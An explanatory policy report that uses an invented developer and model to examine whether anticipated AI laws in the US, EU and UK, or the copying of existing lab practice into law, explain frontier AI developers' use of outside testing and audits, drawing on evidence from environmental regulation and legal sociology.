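# How expected laws shape frontier AI developers' use of external evaluation

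## What external evaluation is, and which legal duties were expected when

External evaluation of artificial intelligence is the assessment of a model's capabilities, risks or safeguards by people who do not work for its developer. This report covers external evaluation at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several US state laws define frontier developers as those whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and add duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies test their own models before release and publish the results in a system card. They also allow testing by private specialist groups and by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Since September 2026, developers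 have also promised to hire outside auditors.

Frontier AI developers often used external evaluation before any law required it. Over the same years, lawmakers in Brussels, Washington, London and several US states were drafting rules or phasing them in. One natural explanation is anticipatory compliance, which means acting on a legal duty before it binds because you expect that it will. This explanation is hard to check, partly because people use "testing" and "audit" for quite different activities, and partly because a signed state law may impose no duties for another eighteen months.

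### Four kinds of outside assessment

Larkfield is an invented company with $2 billion in yearly revenue. It plans to release an invented frontier model, Heron, on 10 December 2026. Like its real counterparts, Larkfield has published a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out which catastrophic dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the framework, Larkfield promises, among other things, to test every new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons and to have its chief safety officer sign off before each release.

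In October Larkfield gives a near-final Heron to a small firm of biosecurity specialists for pre-deployment evaluation, which is what most people mean by outside testing of a model. The specialists spend three weeks trying to get Heron to help with a dangerous pathogen, then write up their findings. For part of that time they use a version with weakened safeguards, because a model that refuses to help may still be capable of helping. They learn only about Heron, and only as much as three weeks and Larkfield's access terms allow. If the findings are bad, Larkfield decides what to do about them. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), giving a model to others mainly for evaluation does not count as "deploying" it, so the October tests do not trigger the reports due at release.

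Larkfield also sends Heron to CAISI, though it could decline and still release the model on the tenth. Day to day, government testing can look much like private testing, though officials may have classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that a private firm lacks. Unlike a drug regulator, CAISI can't block a release. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a June 2026 column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described CAISI as a voluntary testing ground and pointed out that even the draft federal bill then circulating in the House gave no agency a veto over a model's release. President Trump signed an executive order the same month that set up a government review of new frontier models, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes that review as voluntary too.

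A compliance audit checks the company. It happens on a schedule, usually once a year, and the auditor may never use Heron. The auditor needs access to Larkfield's staff and records, including the logs of the biological tests, the unredacted framework, and the date of the safety officer's signature. If Larkfield released Heron on the tenth and the officer signed on the fourteenth, the auditor reports a deviation even if Heron is harmless. But if Larkfield's framework sets a lax threshold for biological risk and the company keeps to it, the audit could find no deviations even if Heron is dangerous. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois's new law as confirmation that companies comply with their own standards.

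The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would have licensed private assessors judge the quality of those standards. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, explains that these assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would decide whether a developer's framework, if properly followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. That is probably closer to what the public imagines an audit to be.

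Another kind of duty requires only disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer releasing a model must summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved." Larkfield meets this duty with two sentences in Heron's system card, one about the biosecurity firm and one about CAISI. If no outsider had evaluated the model, Larkfield could comply by saying so. It may not invent a test, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Reporting no outside evaluation might embarrass Larkfield if its rivals reported more, and that embarrassment could lead it to hire an evaluator, but the statute does not require it to.

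Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the step from disclosure to audit as a change of kind, because developers who only had to document how they manage risk must now demonstrate that their processes work as intended. Critics of relying on disclosure alone can cite California's own expert report on frontier AI. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, quotes that report, which called transparency alone "insufficient" and gave the tobacco industry as the example of companies that distorted public understanding despite the evidence.

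These distinctions determine what can be concluded from a given piece of evidence. If a state requires only disclosure and developers respond by commissioning more tests, they have gone beyond the legal duty, so the duty alone cannot explain the tests. Developers may also, for example, fear embarrassment or expect a stricter law. If developers expect audits, testing models more is not by itself early compliance, because an auditor will ask for different things.

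### Four stages of a legal duty

A duty is *proposed* when it exists only in a bill or in a government's stated plans. It is *enacted* once the bill becomes law, *applicable* from the date developers must comply with it, and *enforceable* from the date an authority can penalize them for not complying.

Most proposed laws fail, some after a legislature has passed them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess risks and put safeguards in place, subject to third-party auditing, before releasing a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly. The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and LegiScan's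 *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September.

Britain has not got even that far. The Labour government that took office in 2024 first planned a narrow bill that would have required companies to submit their models to AISI, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. That year's King's Speech, which set out the government's planned legislation, proposed binding measures but named no AI bill, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Jones (2026) reported in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* that the speech of 13 May 2026 did not include one either.

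A law can change after it is signed and before it is enforced. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, then signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amendments narrowed the group of developers that the law covers, cut the penalties and delayed enforcement to 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). A developer that had prepared for the December text would therefore have prepared for a law that never took effect in that form. The law may change again, since a bill of July 2026, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would add third-party verification. New York has therefore enacted a duty to disclose, but the duty to let outsiders verify is still only a proposal.

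In most places a legal duty becomes enforceable on the day it starts to apply, but the European Union separated the two dates by a year. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the rules applied have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives these dates and describes the Code, which is voluntary. Signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act, but developers can also show this by other means.

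On Heron's release date, California requires a disclosure from Larkfield, which must also comply with the EU rules if it offers the model in Europe. New York's law takes effect three weeks later, and the first Illinois audit duty begins nearly thirteen months after the release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no fixed deadline because it would give large developers one year from enactment to retain a compliance auditor. If Congress passed it in the week of Heron's release, the federal deadline would arrive before the Illinois one. Companies therefore have to plan around expected dates that can change abruptly.

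Larkfield could have reasons to act at any of the four stages. While a duty is only proposed, its wording can still change, and a company that already works with outside testers can offer lawmakers its own method as a model or argue that the problem needs no statute. After enactment, the reasons are practical. Latham & Watkins advise developers to start looking for auditors now, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while people with that expertise may lack audit experience or the independence that Illinois requires. Larkfield also has reason to start keeping records early, because it cannot later produce safety sign-offs that nobody made at the time.

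A duty is legally binding even before it is enforced, and a business customer or investor may ask about it long before a regulator can. Once enforcement starts, violations can bring penalties, but those in the state laws are small for companies of this size. Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.05 percent of Larkfield's yearly revenue. A public lawsuit by the state's attorney general would probably worry the company more.

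Larkfield might also have hired the biosecurity firm for reasons unrelated to law, and the contract would look the same. It may have wanted to find a dangerous capability before its users did, a large customer may have insisted on an outside test, or a rival may have just published one.

### The instruments as they stood in December 2026

The table gives each instrument's stage and the kind of outside assessment it involves. The US entries cover only large frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act sets its own thresholds for who counts as large.

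| Instrument | Main dates | Stage in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI (2023) | President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023; President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | No longer in force | Nothing now. While in force: disclosure to the government of developers' own safety-test results |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Applicable to new models from 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 | Enforceable for new models | Evaluation of systemic-risk models (those under extra duties for their capabilities and reach), which developers may carry out themselves |
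| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the Act | Outside evaluation, with exceptions, for signatories with systemic-risk models |
| California SB 53 | Enacted 29 September 2025; applicable from 1 January 2026 | Enforceable | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026; applicable from 1 January 2027 | Enacted | Disclosure |
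| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; first duties from 1 January 2027; audit duty from 1 January 2028 | Enacted | Disclosure, then a yearly compliance audit |
| US FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Proposed | Nothing yet. If enacted: disclosure, a yearly compliance audit and, for the very largest developers, assessment by an IVO |
| UK frontier AI bill | Binding measures promised July 2024; no bill in the King's Speech of May 2026 | Planned, never introduced | Nothing. The early plan: submission of models to AISI |

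No American law in the table requires developers to have outsiders test a model before release. The closest thing to such a requirement is in the EU Code, which developers may decline to sign. Yet outside testing takes place in both the US and Europe.

### Two questions

A developer that brought in outside evaluators before a legal duty took effect may have been anticipating the law, but it could equally have had any of Larkfield's other motives. Cases where the expectation changed are better evidence of whether expected law causes testing. A US president revoked the 2023 order, and a British government repeatedly delayed its bill. If outside testing declined as a duty became less likely, the expected duty was probably part of the reason for the testing. If testing continued, other motives were enough to sustain it, at least for a while.

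The other question is whether complying early gives a company influence over the final rules. A statute that resembles a company's existing practice is weak evidence of that influence. SB 53 contains a finding that the major developers had already voluntarily established publishing frameworks as an industry best practice, and lawmakers may copy a practice because it exists and seems to work, without any company persuading them. Evidence of influence would be a provision that lawmakers changed because an early complier wanted them to, where the company could not have won the change by lobbying alone.

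## The case that expected law drives outside testing

A company that thinks a law will probably require it to do something in 2028 may find it cheaper to start in 2026, or may hope that doing part of it early will spare it the rest. Economists and political scientists have studied this behavior for about three decades, mostly among polluters, who often made voluntary promises while governments were deciding whether to legislate. Applied to frontier AI, their work suggests that much outside testing is a response to expected law. Developers may have other motives too, but the claim is that without the expected duty they would commission noticeably less testing, or testing of a different kind.

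### Reasons to start early

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, expects a law to require outside testing in eighteen months. Before testing can start, its lawyers and the testers have to agree on who may see what, who may publish, and who pays if something leaks. Its engineers have to prepare a version of the model with weakened safeguards and a safe way for outsiders to use it. If the tests touch on weapons, the testers may need a secure facility. All this takes months, and the first attempt will probably go badly, so Larkfield would rather make that attempt before the law takes effect, when nobody can penalize it.

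A late start could also delay a launch. Larkfield takes in about $167 million in an average month. Delaying one model would cost it only part of that, but the loss could easily be more than the tests cost. But no American law makes release conditional on testing, so a developer that worries about a blocked launch is worrying about Europe, or about a new bill like California's vetoed SB 1047.

Another reason to test is that the future enforcer will have some discretion over whom to investigate first, and a developer with two years of outside tests on file has a record to show. The closest evidence comes from American power plants. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued the owners of 46 plants for violating New Source Review, its rules on new and modified sources of pollution. In *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007) estimated how likely each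 plant was to face a suit, given its past emissions and investments. A likelihood one standard deviation higher was associated with a fall in emissions of about 10 percent just before the lawsuits. The owners were reacting to new enforcement of existing rules, so the nearest AI parallel is the year between when the EU's rules start to apply and when they start to be enforced.

Regulators do not always reward good faith. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied a voluntary EPA program on toxic chemicals, quote the agency's statement that participation was "enforcement neutral," meaning that companies that joined would get no relief from normal enforcement. A later EPA program did offer rewards, including less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits. A developer hoping for leniency would want to know which approach its regulator will take.

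### Bargaining under a threat

So far Larkfield has taken the law as given, but it may also hope to influence whether the law passes. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) gives a standard formal treatment of this idea, using a model from their 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*. In the model, a regulator offers a polluter a choice between cutting emissions voluntarily and risking legislation.

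If a hypothetical bill would cost Larkfield $10 million and has a 50 percent chance of passing, its expected cost is $5 million, so Larkfield should accept any voluntary deal that costs less than that. If the chance falls to 20 percent, Larkfield will pay only up to $2 million, and the regulator has to settle for less testing. The regulator also gains from a deal, because it avoids the trouble of legislating and leaves the company free to find cheap methods. Segerson and Miceli show that with a single firm, there is always some deal that benefits both sides. The firm generally does more under the deal when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the firm can even do as much as is best for society as a whole, though this is not guaranteed.

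Adding more firms makes agreement harder. If Larkfield's tests persuade lawmakers to drop the bill, its rivals also escape the bill without paying anything. Segerson and Miceli conclude that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely. However, *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that must meet a joint target or face an emissions tax, and finds that some firms still have reason to join even though the others free-ride. That matters for frontier AI, where a few companies could plausibly carry the burden for the whole industry.

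*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that act voluntarily to keep their critics from organizing, without making a deal with them. Suppose that campaigners value a law at 10 and would have to spend 6 to get it passed, so they campaign. If the industry voluntarily gives them half of what they want, the law would add only another 5, which is less than they would spend. This deters campaigners by making them better off, whereas companies usually deter competitors from entering a market by making entry less profitable. Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms cut releases of toxic chemicals more where conservation groups had more members, which they took as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. Membership is a rough measure of that threat, since places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution.

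Political scientists call the same threat a "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the state's power to command. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. But once the firms had averted the legislation, governments had only weak control over how they carried out their promises, and differences in market incentives explained why one industry performed better than the other.

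A credible threat does not always work, either. In a paper from the London School of Economics, Meyer examined intermodal transport, which moves freight by a combination of ship, rail and road. Self-regulation failed there even though the European Commission threatened to legislate, the industry believed the threat, and governments had a fairly high degree of control over the private negotiations.

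Bargaining and preparation can look identical from outside, but passing a law affects them differently. Preparation makes most sense when the law is nearly certain. A company that tests to head off a bill loses that reason once the bill passes, although it may still hope to soften the details.

### A rule for when to prepare

The preparation motive is simple enough to write down. Larkfield must choose between preparing now for a possible duty and waiting to see whether the duty binds. Six quantities matter:

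- *p*, the probability that the duty will bind
- *d*, the discount factor, which converts a future cost into today's money
- *k*, the cost of complying in a rush, including any delay to a launch
- *s*, the share of today's preparation that will fit the final rule
- *c*, the cost of preparing now
- *r*, the value of the test results to Larkfield in the meantime

If Larkfield waits, its expected cost in today's money is *p·d·k*. If it prepares, it pays *c*, gets back *r*, and still has to rush the part of the work that turns out not to fit, which has an expected cost of *p·d·(1 − s)·k*. Preparing is therefore cheaper when

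*p·d·s·k > c − r*

In an illustrative case, *c* = 4, *r* = 1 and *k* = 10 in millions of dollars, with *d* = 0.9 and *s* = 1. The right side is 3 and the left side is 9*p*, so Larkfield should prepare if it puts the chance of the duty at more than one third. If only half of the preparation will fit the final rule, *s* is 0.5, the left side falls to 4.5*p*, and the threshold rises to two thirds. Uncertainty about a law's wording can therefore discourage a company as much as uncertainty about whether it will pass.

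The result also depends on *r* and *k*. If *r* were 5, the right side would be negative and Larkfield would test even if it were sure that no law was coming. A developer that badly wants to know whether its model can help build a weapon may be in that position. If *k* were only 3, no probability of a law would be high enough to make Larkfield test, because the left side would be just 2.7 even if the duty were certain. This is a problem for the view, at least for the state laws, because their penalties are small and a large *k* would have to come from scrambling for scarce auditors or from public embarrassment.

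The rule also leaves out a third choice, which is to wait for news and then prepare at the normal pace. Suppose a vote is due in six months, the bill has a 50 percent chance of passing, and Larkfield would still have time to prepare properly afterward. Waiting then has an expected cost of about 2, half of the ordinary cost of 4. Preparing now has a net cost of 3, so Larkfield should wait. The rule therefore applies only once waiting longer would mean having to rush. That point comes sooner for slow work, such as building a secure facility, than for a three-week contract with a biosecurity firm. If expected law is driving developers, the earliest signs should be in the slow preparations.

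### Evidence from polluters

The best-known American test case is the EPA's 33/50 program. In 1991 the agency began asking companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third, and then by half by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed, with no penalty for refusing or dropping out. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms. Cleaner or more ambitious firms might have signed up anyway, so they modeled which firms joined and accounted for this when estimating the program's effect. Firms joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid the liabilities and compliance costs that mandatory rules might bring. Joining led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases from 1991 to 1993. It also lowered firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability, roughly as one would expect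 if firms were paying early to avoid a larger cost later.

By the EPA's count, the national goal of a 50 percent cut was met in 1994, a year early. Whether the program caused the fall is less clear. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) compared 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the program. Only some of the plants had made their own commitment to it. Emissions fell over the period, but the decline was not associated with a plant's commitment. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) found larger cuts at participating plants in a broader sample of 12,463. It also lists other possible reasons for the fall in releases. Two of the chemicals were being phased out under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. Congress had also classed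 the 33/50 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, and firms expected mandatory standards for them from 2000.

That last reason counts against the voluntary program but supports the case for expected law. Firms may have cut early because they expected the standards, whether or not they had signed a pledge.

Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, tried to separate the effect of a threatened rule from that of a voluntary program in metal finishing, an industry of mostly small firms. The EPA proposed limits on the industry's wastewater in 1995 and a stricter version in 2001. From the end of 1997 it also ran a voluntary program that offered free advice and environmental audits. The study follows 199 plants, 65 of which joined the program. Average air emissions fell by 49 percent between 1995 and 2003, from 7,719 pounds a year to 3,924. They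 fell by only 7 percent among the plants that joined, which were cleaner to begin with. After adjusting for such differences, Brouhle and colleagues found that joining had no statistically significant effect over the whole period. But the threatened rule was associated with large cuts in emissions among both participants and non-participants, after the first proposal and again as the stricter one approached.

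They measured the threat of regulation by the change in the share of each plant's emissions that came from chemicals under the proposed rules, and found that total emissions fell more where this share fell. But a plant that cut one of those chemicals for an unrelated reason, such as a cheaper substitute, would also show a falling share and total. The result is therefore consistent with plants responding to expected law, but doesn't prove that they did.

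A lawsuit over power plants gives cleaner evidence, because it changed the probability of regulation for some companies and not for others. In 2005 the EPA announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would tighten limits on sulfur dioxide from coal plants in the eastern United States from 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that the rule should not cover them. Until the court decided, plants in those states had a lower *p* than plants elsewhere. Dorsey's *Waiting for the Courts* (2019) compares how emissions changed in the two groups. Plants less likely to face the rule reduced pollution by 13 percent less on average and invested in fewer expensive pollution controls. Many switched to those controls after the court upheld the rule. The delay raised compliance costs by $124 million.

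An earlier draft, *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey 2017), reports that the hesitant plants bought emissions permits or switched to coal with less sulfur in the meantime. This kept their options open, whereas a scrubber (equipment that removes sulfur from exhaust gas) is a large, irreversible investment. The results were similar when Dorsey looked only at companies that owned plants in both groups of states, so differences between owners can't easily explain them. If AI developers behave the same way, a half-expected law should lead to short testing contracts more readily than to permanent facilities or staff.

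Coal plant owners who cut emissions early could save up permits that would be worth more than later ones under the new rule. A permit dated 2009 or earlier would still cover a full ton of sulfur dioxide, while later ones would cover half a ton. AI developers lack this incentive because no AI law gives similar credit for early tests.

Wang reports a seemingly opposite result, that polluting firms adopted cleaner technology instead of waiting when uncertainty about American climate policy was high. The two findings are compatible if the lawsuit gave some plants a chance of escaping a rule they would otherwise have faced, while uncertainty about climate policy made firms fear rules they had not expected. Wang also finds that EPA penalties and enforcement became more likely in those periods. For frontier AI, uncertainty alone therefore predicts little about how developers will prepare. A challenge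 to an enacted law should slow preparation, while a surprise bill should speed it up.

### What developers should do if the view is right

If expected law drives outside testing, developers should do more of it as the date a legal duty takes effect approaches. A nearer date brings *d* closer to 1, and the wording has usually become more settled, which raises *s*. Developers also have less time left for an orderly start. The increase should begin earlier for the kinds of testing that take longest to arrange.

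Testing should also fall when a government withdraws a duty or stops planning one, as the US did with its 2023 order and Britain did, more slowly, with its bill. The evidence on polluters is of little help here, because the figures from Brouhle and colleagues end in 2003, the year the EPA exempted metal finishers from its rule after finding that the rule would close half of the industry's small contract shops. In any case, we should not expect testing to fall immediately. Most of Larkfield's 4 million might go on setting up its first outside test. If each further round cost only half a million and gave results worth a million, Larkfield would continue after a repeal, even though it would never have started without the law. Better evidence would be developers that had not yet started testing and now never do, or existing arrangements that lapse when they come up for renewal.

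Finally, if expected law drives outside testing, developers should do what the expected rule describes. A company preparing for Illinois's audit should be putting its records in order and looking for an auditor, not commissioning more biological tests. Where several bills are pending, it should favor preparation that would satisfy more than one. Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act call for a yearly compliance audit, so hiring an auditor has a high *s* whichever comes first. Developers' promises since September 2026 to hire outside auditors fit this prediction better than their earlier pre-deployment evaluations do, because no American law required those evaluations. However, a match between what companies do and what a law requires is much weaker evidence if lawmakers copied the requirement from the companies.

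The prediction about dates is the easiest to check, but also the easiest to misread, because outside testing could rise before a deadline for other reasons. Developers may have released more models that year, the models may have become more dangerous, new evaluation firms may have opened, or large customers may have started asking for reports. Lawmakers react to the same events, so more capable models could lead to both the law and the testing without either causing the other. Counting tests per release instead of in total rules out only the increase in releases as an explanation.

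Dorsey could deal with such problems because the court case split otherwise similar plants into two groups. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and most of them face the same laws at the same time, but a few comparisons are still possible. A developer just below the $500 million revenue line has fewer state duties than one just above it, and some models are sold in Europe while others are not. Enforcement dates also change for reasons unrelated to the technology, as when New York delayed its RAISE Act. If developers postponed their preparations for New York by about as long, more dangerous models or more demanding customers could not easily explain the postponement.

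## The case that law copies what labs already do

Developers' practice and the law may also match because lawmakers wrote down what developers were already doing. On this view, the leading developers published safety policies and brought in outside testers for their own reasons, and legislators later adopted those practices because they wanted workable rules. Expected law would then explain little about why developers use external evaluation.

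When Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow." It cited its system cards, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, and similar approaches at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also describes much of the law as codifying existing practice, but says only that major companies "claim" to follow these practices.

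A company has reasons to present a law it supports as modest, so SB 53's drafting history is better evidence. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly third-party compliance audits from 2030, a late date that the California State Assembly said would give the young auditing industry time to grow. By September 2025 legislators had removed the audits to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's RAISE Act also lost the third-party audit included in earlier drafts. In both states, lawmakers kept duties that the leading developers could largely meet already and dropped one that would have been mostly new to them.

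That pattern could arise without copying, because if opponents strike out whatever is unfamiliar, the remaining text will look like existing practice. The committee's analysis also traces SB 53 to the vetoed SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report of the governor's expert group, so the labs were not the only model.

### How grievance procedures became a legal defense

Sociologists of law use the term "legal endogeneity" for the theory that the organizations a law regulates help to produce its meaning. An organization's own practices can then become the measure of whether it obeys the law. Lauren Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger used the term in a 1999 article, and Edelman developed the theory in her 2016 book *Working Law*.

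Their main example is the grievance procedure, a formal process for employees to complain about unfair treatment. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed workplace discrimination in very general terms, without requiring grievance procedures or explaining what employers had to do to comply. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traced personnel practices in 52 organizations over time and found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s set off the spread of formal grievance procedures for nonunion employees. Arbitrary management had come to look illegitimate, and a formal procedure was a visible way for employers to show that their management was not arbitrary.

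According to Dobbin's *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's book, personnel managers and consultants then exaggerated the legal risk to persuade executives to adopt such measures. When employees sued, the employers' lawyers pointed to the procedures as evidence of good faith. Judges at first mentioned the procedures only occasionally, then began to treat them as relevant but not enough to clear an employer. In 1998 the Supreme Court accepted them as a defense in certain harassment cases. This meant a judge could check that a procedure existed and overlook evidence that harassment was still widespread. Dobbin concludes that such measures are sustained by "evidence that they work in court," whether or not they reduce discrimination.

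This history supports the copying view less clearly than it first appears to. The statute came before the procedures, and employers adopted them because they were unsure what it required. That resembles anticipatory compliance, except that the law was already in force and only its meaning was in doubt. The copying came later, when judges adopted the employers' interpretation. The procedures spread more slowly after federal pressure on employers eased after 1980, but they did not disappear. Outside testing of AI could likewise outlive a rule that prompted it.

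*Let's Talk* (2019), which applies Edelman's theory to financial regulation, identifies three contributing factors: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries, such as lawyers and consultants who interpret the law for companies. Frontier AI has all three. SB 53 only requires a developer to explain whether and how it assesses risks, and sets no particular standard for those assessments. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Such incidents are so rare that a year without one reveals little about how well developers test their models. Law firms are already advising developers on how to comply.

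Judges did most of the copying in the civil rights case, whereas SB 53 is a statute. But Dobbin reads the theory as covering regulators and legislators too. After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to hold executives to account. Corporations proposed new ethics codes, regulators endorsed them, and consultants then drafted standard versions that Dobbin describes as toothless.

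### The White House commitments of July 2023

The most detailed early promise of outside testing came on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists internal and external red-teaming first, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The companies promised a testing program that drew on independent experts for every major public release of a model more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available. The tests would cover biological, chemical and radiological dangers, cyberattacks, the use of tools, self-replication, and social harms such as discrimination. The companies also promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations. A legislator drafting an AI law in 2025 could have taken many ideas from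 these commitments.

Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that the promise left open whether outside experts would see the version about to go on sale or an earlier one that might still change. The promise also left open how the results would affect the decision to release.

But the companies made these promises expecting legislation. The White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations," and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, noted that policymakers around the world were considering new laws and said the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to that discussion. So if legislators later copied the commitments, they copied something companies had written partly for them to use.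 Ee and O'Brien could not yet tell whether the commitments would help build regulation or block it.

The expiry clause could also let a company treat SB 53 as replacing its 2023 promise to use outside testers, if it decided that the two covered the same issues. The commitments do not make clear whether a state law can trigger the clause. SB 53 requires a large developer only to report how far outsiders were involved in its assessments, so a company that read the commitments this way would need another reason to keep using outside testers.

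### Practice as the legal standard

California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) in effect makes developers' own system cards the official reporting form, because a developer that includes the required information in its system card complies with the reporting duty. The law also requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" and use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. New York's frameworks must address the same topics, according to Davis Polk. The *RAISE Act* reporting duties also borrow California's language, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that a system card is enough to meet them. Because New York's lawmakers were copying California, their law is not an independent case of lawmakers copying labs.

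When a law refers to best practice, the duty it imposes can also change without a legislative vote. Suppose large developers come to regard three weeks of outside biological testing as normal, and Larkfield writes this into its framework. If the industry later settles on one week, Larkfield can revise the framework, publish its justification within 30 days, and follow the shorter schedule. Developers also have an organized way to influence that consensus. Within a week of the White House announcement, four of the seven companies had set up the Frontier Model Forum, whose aims, according to Ee and O'Brien, include identifying best practices.

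The California clause currently requires a developer to describe how it approaches best practice, but does not make best practice a legal minimum. It would come closer to doing so if courts accepted a conventional framework as proof that a developer had been careful, as they did with grievance procedures.

Critics worry that developers could then satisfy the law without making anyone safer. ARI objects that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it identifies in a model already in use. The company must follow its own framework, including any promise to reduce such a risk, but it decides what to promise. A copied practice can still be useful, for example if an outside test finds a dangerous flaw. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) leaves open when symbolic measures might be effective.

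### Why developers would add new tests

Even if lawmakers copied all their rules from what labs already do, that would explain only what the rules contain, not why developers started outside testing or why they would add a test they had never done before.

Developers may have reasons other than expected laws to use external evaluation. Government testers may know things about weapons that a company does not. Customers may insist on outside tests, although some of that demand follows the law. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* advises employers to ask AI vendors whether they comply with frameworks like those in SB 53. A developer may want proof of care in case someone sues after an accident, or may fear for its reputation. Its staff may object to releasing a model that no outsider has examined. The 2023 commitments list successful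 products, public confidence and national security as reasons for red-teaming.

The evidence that law copies existing practice is also weaker for outside testing than for documentation. The legislature's finding that developers had established an industry best practice concerns the frameworks they publish, and Anthropic's examples of existing practice were its policy and its system cards. Neither shows that outside testing was routine before lawmakers took an interest in it.

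Compliance audits are even harder to explain as law copying what labs already do. Lawmakers had been proposing such audits since SB 1047 in 2024, when developers had no comparable practice to copy. Illinois enacted its yearly audit requirement in July 2026, and developers began promising to hire auditors in September. This sequence fits much better with the view that developers respond to expected law, although they have only promised audits so far, and another event in 2026 may have prompted those promises.

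A law that copies what the leading labs already do can still change behavior, because those practices may be new to other developers. According to the same legislative finding, not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and those that weren't would have had something to prepare for. The leading labs may need the law too. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, labs could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. If so, the law would prevent a decline, and steady testing could be a sign that it was working.

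### Telling the two accounts apart

The most useful evidence would compare when each developer began each kind of external test with when a bill or official plan first proposed requiring it. The date of enactment is too late, because companies may start to prepare while a duty is still only a proposal. Suppose a developer called Larkfield has used outside testers for biological risks since 2024 and adds outside cyber testers in 2026. If a bill requiring outside cyber testing appeared in 2025, expected law is a plausible reason for the addition. If the first such bill appeared in 2027, lawmakers more likely copied existing practice, and Larkfield must have had another motive.

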